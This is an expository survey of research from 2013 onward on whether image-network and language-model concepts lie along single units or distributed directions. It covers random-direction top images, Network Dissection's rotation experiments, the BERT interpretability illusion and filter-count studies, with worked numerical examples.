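# Evidence from image networks, 2013 to 2019, that concepts are encoded in directions rather than single units

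## Units, directions and bases in an image network

Image-recognition networks are computer programs that learn to name what a picture shows from labelled photographs rather than hand-written rules. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the answers are right, and whatever the network has learned about wheels, for example, is then in the activity of its internal parts, called units. One unit might respond only to wheels, in which case a person could hope to understand the network by studying its units one at a time. Or "wheel" might correspond to a pattern over many units, which amounts to a direction in a space that has one axis per unit. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers tested both ideas on image networks and got results that are hard to reconcile. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began the dispute by reporting that random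 mixtures of units looked as meaningful as single ones.

### What a convolutional layer puts out

An artificial neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a fixed function. In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small window, called a filter, and the layer applies the same filter at every position in the image to produce a map of responses. For example, a filter whose weights match a vertical edge gives a high number wherever the image has a vertical edge. Each layer has many filters and therefore produces a stack of maps. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures this stack as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the filter. Here, a "unit" is one filter together with its map. The literature also uses "channel" for this, and "neuron" for either the whole map or a single cell of the cube.

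Much of the evidence comes from AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 classes (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million pictures centred on objects. Researchers also trained the same design on Places, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and coasts, whose 205-category version holds 2.4 million images. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters and a grid of 13 by 13 positions, so it produces 43,264 numbers per image.

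Treating an image as a point in space requires a single number per unit. In *Net2Vec*, a study of how filters jointly encode concepts, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) average each unit's map over all positions to test whether a concept occurs anywhere in the image. For conv5, this gives 256 numbers. To locate the concept, they keep the positions separate and have 256 numbers for each one. Each list of 256 numbers is an activation vector, a point in a space with 256 axes. The choice of method matters a little because averaging dilutes a strong response to a small wheel in one corner.

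### Scoring an image along a direction

A direction is a list of weights, one per unit. To score an image along it, multiply each unit's response by its weight and add up the products. This is the dot product of the activation vector **a** with the weights **w**:

**w** · **a** = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A single unit is also a direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others. Bau's course notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), point out that these one-unit directions are at right angles to each other, since the dot product of any two is zero. Together they form the natural basis. Directions that combine several units can also represent something recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which generates the images that most strongly activate a chosen part of a network, adds a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit and gets a black and white mosaic.

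An imaginary layer has only two units and receives four photographs as input. Both units have a value of 2 when a photograph contains neither a dog nor a wheel. A dog raises both values by 1. A wheel raises unit 1 by 1 and lowers unit 2 by 1.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog only | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Wheel only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
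| Dog and wheel | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

A 3 on unit 1 can mean that a picture has only a dog or only a wheel, and a 2 on unit 2 can mean that it has both or neither. No cutoff on either unit alone picks out the dog pictures or the wheel pictures. But the layer encodes both concepts in directions that combine the two units. The weights (1, 1) give 6 whenever there is a dog and 4 otherwise, and the weights (1, −1) give 2 whenever there is a wheel and 0 otherwise.

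### Rotating the axes

If the axes of this space are rotated by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are the difference and the sum of the old ones, each divided by √2 to keep lengths the same. The wheel-only photograph moves from (3, 1) to (1.41, 2.83). Across the four photographs, the first new coordinate is 1.41 with a wheel and 0 without, and the second is 4.24 with a dog and 2.83 without. Someone inspecting this layer one coordinate at a time would now find a perfect wheel detector and a perfect dog detector, though neither old coordinate was a perfect detector of wheels or dogs.

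The rotation neither adds nor removes information. If Q is the rotation matrix, its inverse is its transpose Qᵀ, which takes (1.41, 2.83) back to (3, 1). Rotations also preserve dot products, so (Q**w**) · (Q**a**) = **w** · **a**. A unit in the next layer that applied the weights **w** to the old responses **a** can therefore apply Q**w** to the new ones and get the same total.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) make the same argument for a whole network in *Network Dissection*, their paper on a method for matching units to labelled visual concepts. If f is everything up to the chosen layer and g is everything after it, the network computes g(f(x)) on an image x. Replacing the layer's output with the rotated version r = Qf(x), and g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), produces a new network that gives the same answer as the old one on every image. Accuracy therefore can't be used to decide which axes to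 examine, and Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a separate quality that needs its own measurement.

### Why the units' own axes might matter anyway

If a network did nothing but take weighted sums, its axes would be arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) shows this for two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. The product W₂W₁x equals W₂O⁻¹OW₁x for any rotation O, so the first layer's units could carry any rotated mixture of their original values without changing the output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. There is no reason to expect any particular number in such a list to be special. The paper uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that do stand out because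 of something in the network's design.

In most image networks the axes stand out because of the function between the layers, usually the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone, and it does so for each unit separately. Suppose two sets of totals just before the ReLU are (1, 2) and (0, 3). Neither contains a negative number, so the ReLU changes neither, and later layers can tell them apart. If they are first rotated by the same 45 degrees, they become (−0.71, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12). The ReLU then turns both into (0, 2.12), and no later layer can tell them apart. A rotation before the ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, although the same rotation after it is harmless.

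This may give training an incentive to align concepts with units. A unit devoted to one concept has its own cutoff, so it can stay at zero until the evidence for that concept is strong enough, which removes faint false signals. A concept that lies diagonally across several units has no such cutoff in that layer. However, Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis does not guarantee alignment.

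Brown and colleagues later ran two experiments that bear on how strong the incentive is. In the first, they took a convolutional network that had reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. They rotated the first layer's totals at random before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the others, then did the same with the second layer, and so on up the network. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights, and it rose more for later layers. So the network does not perform as well with an arbitrary set of axes. In the second, they found that networks trained from different random starting points do not end up with matching units, even when the networks are very wide. Many sets of axes seem to work, and training settles on one of them. These results do not show whether the units stand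 for anything a person could name, since the rotation experiment measures only accuracy.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the cause more directly by moving the nonlinearity. Bird built small networks that compress and reconstruct images, and made the activation function (tanh, in the main example) act along rotated axes instead of along the units. The method sweeps a cone through the activation space and measures the share of activation vectors inside it at each angle. In a trained network with 24 units, using a cone of about 26 degrees around its centre line, this share peaked clearly at the rotated axes. Across the networks tested, activations were arranged around the activation function's axes, with no bias toward the units. This is good evidence that the units' axes are special only because the activation function normally acts along them. The networks were tiny,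 however, and Bird notes that a clustering of all activations only suggests one concept per axis. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) removes the cause altogether by defining activation functions that give the same result whether a rotation is applied before or after them, so that no axis stands out.

### Local and distributed codes

The question of whether one unit represents one concept is older than image networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses "one computing element for each entity". In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. They saw practical advantages in distributed representations. For example, if chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, a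 network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically raise its estimate that gorillas do too, because the two patterns share connections.

Neuroscientists call the extreme case of a local code a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one's grandmother and to nobody else. Many of them have rejected the idea since the early 1970s, according to Plaut and McClelland (2010) in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a reply to an attempt to revive it. Plaut and McClelland argue that a code is local or distributed only relative to some set of entities. In a model of reading with one unit per letter in each position, for example, the code is local for letters and distributed for words. Similarly, a layer of an image network with separate units for wheels, windows and doors would be local for parts and distributed for cars. They also point out that nobody can establish that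 a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. A "dog unit" in an image network is therefore a dog unit only relative to the pictures and labels used to test it.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

When someone says that a network stores concepts in directions, they may mean any of the following.

(a) For a given concept, some combination of units is a better detector than the best single unit.

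(b) Single units are no more meaningful than arbitrary directions in the same space.

(c) The layer represents more concepts than it has units.

Claim (a) is the weakest, and Fong and Vedaldi found that it held for most of the concepts they tried. Part of this result is nearly guaranteed because, as they note, a single filter is itself a combination with all the weight on one unit. On the images used for fitting, the best combination must therefore do at least as well as the best unit. The useful evidence is the size of the gap and whether it persists on new images.

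A large gap does not make single units arbitrary. Olah (2023), in the informal note *Distributed Representations*, discusses a code for coloured shapes with one unit for every pairing of colour and shape. With four colours and four shapes, that makes 16 units. The best single unit for detecting "red", say the one for red circles, misses every other red shape, while the sum of the four red units detects them all. Claim (a) is therefore true of "red" in this layer by a wide margin. Claim (b) is false, because every unit has an exact meaning, while a random mixture of the 16 responds to a jumble of coloured shapes. Olah also warns that fitted weights would easily detect "red" here, although it seems wrong to say that the layer has a "red" feature at all.

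(a) also does not show that the layer holds more concepts than units. In the dog-and-wheel table, a combination of units beats the best single unit for each concept, even though there are only two concepts and two units. Chan (2024) explains in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* that if there are no more concepts than units and the concepts lie at right angles to each other, some rotation will give each concept its own axis, but if there are more concepts than units, no rotation can. Later researchers called the second case superposition. A layer whose axes are merely rotated relative to its concepts is distributed only in what Olah calls a trivial sense.

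Bau and colleagues set out to test claim (b). One of their two hypotheses is that most directions represent meaningful concepts, and units look meaningful only because almost any direction would. The other is that meaningful directions are rare and training has aligned them with the units. Claim (b) does not imply (c) either. Rotating the two-unit layer by a random angle instead of 45 degrees makes its units arbitrary directions, but the layer still encodes only two concepts.

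The usual argument for (c) compares the number of filters with the number of concepts. Fong and Vedaldi reason that a layer has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network needs to interpret a complex scene, so at least some concepts must share filters. Conv5 of AlexNet has 256 filters, for example, and the image collection on which they tested it has labels for 1,197 concepts. But the labels describe the pictures, and the layer may not represent most of them. Chan gives the hypothetical case of a world with ten million features and a model with a width of 10,000 that represents only ten of them. Some labels may also not need their own direction. Four colour units and four shape units can represent four colours, four shapes and all 16 coloured shapes, because "red circle" is the case where "red" and "circle" are both active. These eight units therefore cover 24 nameable concepts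 while their eight basic directions stay at right angles.

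## Random directions compared with single units

Before 2013, researchers usually worked out what a unit did by looking up the pictures that activated it most. If those pictures all showed wheels, they concluded that the unit detected wheels. Szegedy and colleagues objected that researchers who did this were assuming the units' own axes were the right directions to examine. They tested the assumption by looking up the pictures with the highest activation along random directions.

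### Top images along a random direction

Their procedure is short. Take a set of held-out images, meaning images that the network did not see in training. For a given unit, find the images with the highest responses and see what they have in common. Then draw a random weight for every unit in the layer, score the images along that direction, and look at the top ones again. If φ(x) is the activation vector of image x, and I is the set of held-out images, the search is for

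x′ = argmax φ(x) · **v**, over all x in I

where **v** is either a single-unit direction or a random one.

They first tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another were nearly all 2s. The random directions also grouped similar digits. The top images for one were almost all 5s, those for another were 2s with a loop at the lower left, and those for a third were 2s and 3s with a round stroke at the upper right. They then repeated the comparison on AlexNet with ImageNet's validation images, and the top images again looked meaningful for both single units and random directions. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole holds most of the meaning. They saw a parallel in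 word embeddings, where other researchers had already found many meaningful directions.

The evidence for this was thin, consisting of a few rows of images per condition with captions the researchers wrote themselves. They did not count how many units and how many random directions looked meaningful, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two. They also had no independent raters to judge the rows without knowing where they came from. Such raters matter because the captions are loose enough that most rows of digits will fit some description. One random direction is "sensitive to upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", and one unit's caption also contains an "or". Nor did the researchers test an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the apparent meaning is there before training.

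Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that top images show a layer's behaviour on only a small part of its possible inputs, which turned out to be the weak point of this method.

### Why almost any direction can look meaningful

In a hypothetical example, a layer has two units and the network is shown 400 photographs, 100 each of dogs, buses, kitchens and beaches. Photographs of the same kind produce similar activations, so they form a cluster in the activation space, and every photograph lies within 0.5 of the centre of its cluster. The table gives the score of each centre along four directions of length 1.

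| Cluster | Centre | Unit 1: (1, 0) | Unit 2: (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (9, 4) | 9 | 4 | 8.6 | −9.6 |
| Buses | (7, 9) | 7 | 9 | 11.4 | −11 |
| Kitchens | (1, 12) | 1 | 12 | 10.2 | −8 |
| Beaches | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | −2 |

Along a direction of length 1, a photograph's score differs from its cluster centre's score by at most 0.5. So if one centre scores more than 1 above every other, the ten top photographs all come from its cluster. The top ten are all dogs for unit 1 and all kitchens for unit 2, but they are also all buses for the arbitrary mixture (0.6, 0.8) and all beaches for (−0.8, −0.6). More than four in five directions in this plane have one centre that scores this far above the rest. The others point almost midway between two neighbouring clusters, whose centres then have nearly equal scores.

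The top ten photographs for most directions belong together because the activation vectors form clusters, and a rotation moves the clusters without breaking them up. A viewer who saw only these photographs would find most directions meaningful, but the coherent rows are no evidence about whether training has favoured the units. Some clustering would occur even in an untrained network, since nearly identical pictures produce nearly identical activation vectors whatever the weights are. A real layer has hundreds of units and the collection has many more kinds of picture than this example, so the leads are often smaller and more of the rows are mixed, which is a good reason to count the coherent ones.

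### Scoring every unit against labelled images

Bau and colleagues replaced the viewer's impression with a score computed over an entire labelled collection of images. They built this collection, Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), from five existing image sets. Its 1,197 concepts include 11 colours, 47 textures and 584 kinds of object. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

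Network Dissection treats each unit as an attempt to mark out a concept in these images, and scores it as follows.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's responses at all positions. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of these responses exceed, so that P(a > T) = 0.005.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and highlight every place where it reaches T. Call the highlighted region M.
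3. Compare M with the region L that has the label for a given concept, adding up over the images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

For example, if the unit highlights 600 pixels, wheels cover 1,000 pixels, and the two regions share 400, the union is 1,200 pixels and the IoU is 0.33. The score falls if the unit highlights something that is not a wheel or misses a wheel. The sums leave out images with no labels of the relevant type, because Broden's sources did not all label the same things.

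A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that two regions of equal size pass it when they share only about 8% of their area. It has to be low because each unit highlights such a small share of the images. In Broden, for instance, where every pixel has a colour label, a colour that covers more than about an eighth of the pixels cannot reach 0.04 even if every pixel the unit highlights has that colour. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

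A unit that passes the IoU threshold for several concepts keeps only the label with the highest IoU. The layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts among these labels, so ten units labeled "dog" add only one to the score.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, checked Network Dissection's labels. Earlier raters had written short descriptions of AlexNet's units, and other raters had confirmed the descriptions for 194 of the 256 units in conv5. For each of these units, the workers saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. They accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human descriptions but 37% of the labels, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns.

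*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, breaks down the conv5 figures by type. Raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. Some disagreements are about wording. For one unit in the fourth layer, the method's label was "crosswalk", while a person had written "horizontal lines". In conv5, the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated, the score therefore approximates human judgement reasonably well for objects but poorly for textures.

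### Rotating the 256 units of conv5

If most directions are meaningful, replacing the 256 units with 256 random directions should change which concepts the layer detects, but not how many. If training has aligned concepts with units, it should detect fewer concepts after the replacement.

Bau and colleagues rotated the 256-dimensional space of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places, using a rotation drawn uniformly at random. Each new axis is a weighted mixture of all 256 maps, and they scored it the same way they had scored the units. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original.

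A large drop would be expected if the concepts lie along the units. The squares of the weights on a new axis add up to 1, so with 256 units a typical weight is about 1/16. Suppose that every unit fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that a wheel raises one of them by 8. Wheels then stand out by eight standard deviations on that unit, but typically by only half a standard deviation on a random axis, where the wheel adds 8 × 1/16 and the combined fluctuations still have a standard deviation of 1. Wheels would therefore be scattered among everything else that scores highly on the random axis. Real units do not fluctuate independently, and when one kind of picture activates many of them together, a random axis can still pick it out. This may be why some detectors survived the rotation.

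They also tried partial rotations. A rotation in 256 dimensions turns 128 separate planes, each by its own angle. The matrix Q^α turns every plane by a fraction α of that angle, so α = 0 leaves the units unchanged and α = 1 is the full rotation. The number of unique detectors declined gradually as α rose. After a small turn, each new axis still consists mostly of one old unit, and it loses that unit's concept only as the other units' share of the axis grows.

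In theory, the rest of the network can undo the rotation exactly. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it can also learn to work with rotated axes. They took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% on Places365, a version of Places with 365 types of scene. They froze everything up to the pooled output of conv5, then reset and retrained the three layers above it. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with randomly rotated ones. So the rotation made the axes much harder to match with labelled concepts but hardly affected scene recognition. Rotating a layer before the ReLU causes a large loss of accuracy, but here the rotation came after it.

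The drop occurs in more than one network and with more than one choice of Q. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and both networks had far fewer detectors afterwards. The Places365 network lost more, which they attribute to it having more detectors at the start.

They also tracked the number of detectors during training, which partly supplies the untrained comparison that Szegedy and colleagues lacked. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. Some units settled early, including one that already responded to snowy mountains at step 2,446. Others changed concept during training, including two that detected roads before they detected cars and aeroplanes. Three more networks of the same design, trained from different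 random starting points, ended up with similar numbers of detectors.

Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's responses and usually speeds up training, seems to reduce the alignment. A network trained with it had significantly fewer detectors than the baseline, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for training to rotate the axes, with much the same effect as their own random rotations, but they call this an intuition and did not test it. If they are right, the degree of alignment depends on the training method, and a result for AlexNet may not hold for later networks.

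### How both results can hold

For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues also compared the top images of the best single unit in conv5 with those of the best axis in the rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the unit had both a higher IoU and more consistent top images. The rotated axis for "head" had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

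The direction (0.6, 0.8) in the table above behaves the same way. Its top ten photographs are all buses. But the buses score between 10.9 and 11.9 and the kitchens between 9.7 and 10.7, so a cutoff of 9.5 also includes all the kitchens, and the IoU for "bus" is 0.5. The top photographs for unit 2 are kitchens, and a cutoff of 10.5 separates them perfectly from everything else. Someone who looked only at the top ten would rate the direction and unit 2 equally.

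Szegedy and colleagues could therefore have been wrong about the units, even though random directions do often have coherent top images. Those images are a tiny and unusual sample of what a direction responds to, so they don't show that random directions are as good as units at picking out a concept. The count of detectors is much better evidence on this point because it covers a whole labelled collection and treats units and random directions alike.

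*Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that experience with GoogLeNet, another network trained on ImageNet, was broadly consistent with both results: random directions "often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than basis directions". The paper gives no figures for either rate and shows only hand-picked random directions, so this is an informed impression rather than a third measurement.

They also described a GoogLeNet unit that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, and took such cases as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right units of meaning. But they admitted to having almost no idea how to choose better directions, or whether especially meaningful directions exist. A unit that responds to both foxes and cars may still detect either one better than a random mixture of several hundred units does.

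### Misleading top examples in a language model

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the blind ratings that were missing in 2013, but for a language network. The network turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They fed it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

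The top sentences for neuron 221 had a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern differed between datasets. In Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so anyone who looked only at Quora would have called 221 a song neuron. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates and described events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase.

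To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
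|---|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

This matches the result Szegedy and colleagues had reported and adds a count and a baseline. Random directions did as well as neurons, and both did far better than chance. Where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. But the patterns did not hold across datasets, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron when they compared the annotations. Many directions can therefore seem meaningful in one dataset even when their labels fail in the next.

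Their explanation is much the same as in the example of the four clusters. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the top ten along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, distinct enough for a simple linear classifier to tell the four apart with high accuracy. Changing the collection changes which cluster lies farthest out along a given direction. They also compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. If the patterns come from local clusters, the two sets of distances should overlap more for the neurons that annotators found meaningful than for the others. The overlap was larger for the meaningful neurons, but it was small for both groups, averaging 0.026 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1.

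Unusual sentences add to the illusion. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest took up 48% of all the top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric took up 56 places. So annotators who thought they were looking at different neurons were sometimes looking at the same few sentences. But the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1%, or even 10%, of sentences. The annotators also varied, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

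BERT may still have meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs in a single collection. It happened for 23% to 30% of them, depending on the collection, and 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four collections, which chance would almost never produce. There are real regularities along these directions, but looking at ten top sentences is a bad way to find them.

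The BERT study's finding that neurons and random directions were equally interpretable may not carry over to image networks. The layer it examined has no ReLU acting on each number separately, so there is less reason for concepts to line up with single neurons. The study also compared neurons with random directions only by their top examples, the method it discredits. Its warning about datasets does carry over. Network Dissection avoids part of the problem by using all of Broden rather than just the top images, but Broden is still one collection.

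### What a random rotation cannot settle

The rotation experiment's fixed vocabulary limits how its results can be interpreted. As Bau and colleagues point out, a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to a person. The same is true of a rotated axis, so the comparison is fair unless the labels suit the units better. That could happen if random directions responded consistently to patterns that English has no short word for, because the method would count those directions as meaningless. The human ratings do not rule this out, since the raters judged single units and not rotated axes.

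The other, more serious limit is that the experiment compares units only with random directions, never with the best direction for a concept. In 256 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance (typically about 86 degrees). If "wheel" lay along a particular combination of 40 units, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it. The best single wheel unit might then beat every random axis even if it detected wheels much less well than the combination. The drop of 80% is good evidence that the units are better than arbitrary directions, but not that they are the best ones available. It also doesn't show how many concepts lie along combinations of units.

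Comparing two networks with each other avoids the need for a vocabulary of labels. If the axes were arbitrary, one network's units should match another's no better than random mixtures of units do. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, tested this on four designs of image network, each trained twice on ImageNet from different random starting points. They took the response at the centre of each unit's map and paired the two networks' units one to one to maximise the correlation between paired responses. They then applied a random rotation to one of the networks and found the best pairing again.

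| Network | Correlation with original axes, lowest to highest layer score | Correlation after rotation, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

Rotation almost always lowered the match. The drop ranged from 42% to 90% across layers of VGG19 but was under 3% in one layer of ResNet50. This qualifies the finding from 2023 that separately trained networks do not end up with matching units. The units match better than arbitrary axes would, but the match is far from complete, and Kapoor and colleagues got higher scores when they allowed any rotation of one network to fit the other. Measuring the match did not require naming any concepts.

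They also found that nearly all the similarity between networks appears within the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levels off. They infer that the similarity comes mainly from the images and the network's design, and much less from the final solution to the task. The timing fits Network Dissection, where object detectors began to appear after about one pass.

Similar axes also appear outside image classifiers. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that axes are consistent between different people's brains, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also found that these axes have practical advantages, such as representing an input with fewer active neurons.

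Two networks could share an axis that responds to a jumble of things, so agreement between networks does not show that an axis is meaningful. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tests agreement and meaning separately in 12 language models, using the same gradual rotation Q^α as Network Dissection. Besides random rotations, it includes a comparison that Network Dissection lacked, using gradient descent to search for the rotation whose single axes best match the target and then testing that rotation on new data.

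To measure agreement between models, they matched each unit of one model to the most strongly correlated unit of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. To measure meaning, they looked for the single unit that best tracked some property of the input, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or the pleasantness of the thing a word names. The original axes again did better on average for every type of property, by 0.02 to 0.05 in correlation.

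The best rotation did much better still, in all 12 models and for every target. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks together did equally well, so the improvement does not depend on tailoring a rotation to each property. These models therefore have a set of axes, at right angles to each other, that match the tested properties far better than the units do. De Varda and colleagues would have seen only that the units beat random axes if they had stopped at the random rotations, as Bau and colleagues did.

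De Varda and colleagues also checked when the units' advantage over random axes arises, by comparing pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. The advantage was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and grew to 0.014 by the end, with most of the growth late in training. Training therefore produces most of the advantage, even though these layers, like the one in BERT, have no function that acts on each unit separately. They suggest that one possible cause is the way Adam, a common training algorithm, scales each weight's update separately.

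Single units seem to fare better in image networks than in language models. De Varda and colleagues report that the later published version of Khosla and colleagues' work found the original axes of convolutional networks to be much closer to the best possible alignment than those of language models. They suggest that language may require the same units to serve more purposes at once. However, this alignment is measured against the axes of other networks and of brains, and two systems can have closely matching axes that are not the best detectors of anything in Broden. Researchers had to fit the weights to labelled wheels to find out how much the best direction for "wheel" outperforms the best wheel unit.

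## How many filters it takes to recognise an object or a part

If a layer has one filter for cats, a classifier that uses only that filter should recognise cats almost as well as one that uses the whole layer. If the layer spreads "cat" over many filters, the single-filter classifier should do much worse. The whole-layer classifier uses a combination of units fitted to the concept, which the rotation experiment lacked. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) made this comparison for 20 kinds of object, and other researchers soon compared single filters with groups of filters for parts such as wheels and heads.

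### What a cat filter would have to do

A well-known "cat neuron" came from a network that learned from unlabelled frames of YouTube videos. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) searched this network for the neuron that best separated 10,000 cat faces from 18,409 other pictures. The neuron did respond to cats, but it classified only 74.8% of the pictures correctly. The best neuron in the same network before training scored 66.0%, and always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%.

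Many claims that a filter detects one kind of object, such as cats, rested only on the pictures that activate it most strongly. Agrawal and colleagues object that these pictures don't show how the filter responds to other cats. A cat filter equivalent to a grandmother cell would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. It would need high precision, meaning that most pictures that activate it above some cutoff are cats, and high recall, meaning that most pictures of cats activate it above that cutoff.

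Average precision (AP) combines the two without needing a cutoff. To compute it for cats, we rank all the pictures by the filter's response and, at each cat picture, calculate the share of pictures up to and including it that show cats. AP is the average of these shares. It is 1 if every cat ranks above everything else, and roughly the share of cats in the collection if the order is random. If 100 out of 1,000 pictures show cats, and a filter ranks ten cats first but the other 990 pictures in random order, its AP is only about 0.22, even though its top ten are all cats, as a perfect filter's would be.

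In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in the layer of AlexNet that follows conv5. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. This is well above the threshold in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which required 75% of a unit's top 60 pictures to fit its label. But 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues also checked the units that Network Dissection had ranked highest for buses in three other networks, and none reached 75%. They conclude that the hidden layers of these networks contain no object detectors. This conclusion is strict, because each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is so rare that even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than hits.

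Agrawal and colleagues used an easier test with only 20 classes, computing the AP of each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's conv5 on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs with a labelled box around each object. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had filters that came close to the ideal. For most classes, even the best filters lost a lot of precision at modest levels of recall. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, had formed a similar impression just from looking at the pictures that activated each unit most strongly. They described a few class-tuned units alongside a distributed code for shape, texture and colour, and showed one unit that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

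### Counting filters in conv5

To find out how many filters it takes to recognise a class, Agrawal and colleagues reduced each boxed object to 256 numbers, each filter's highest response anywhere in the box. Discarding the positions of these responses only slightly lowers the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier that uses conv5, from 43.2% to 41.5%.

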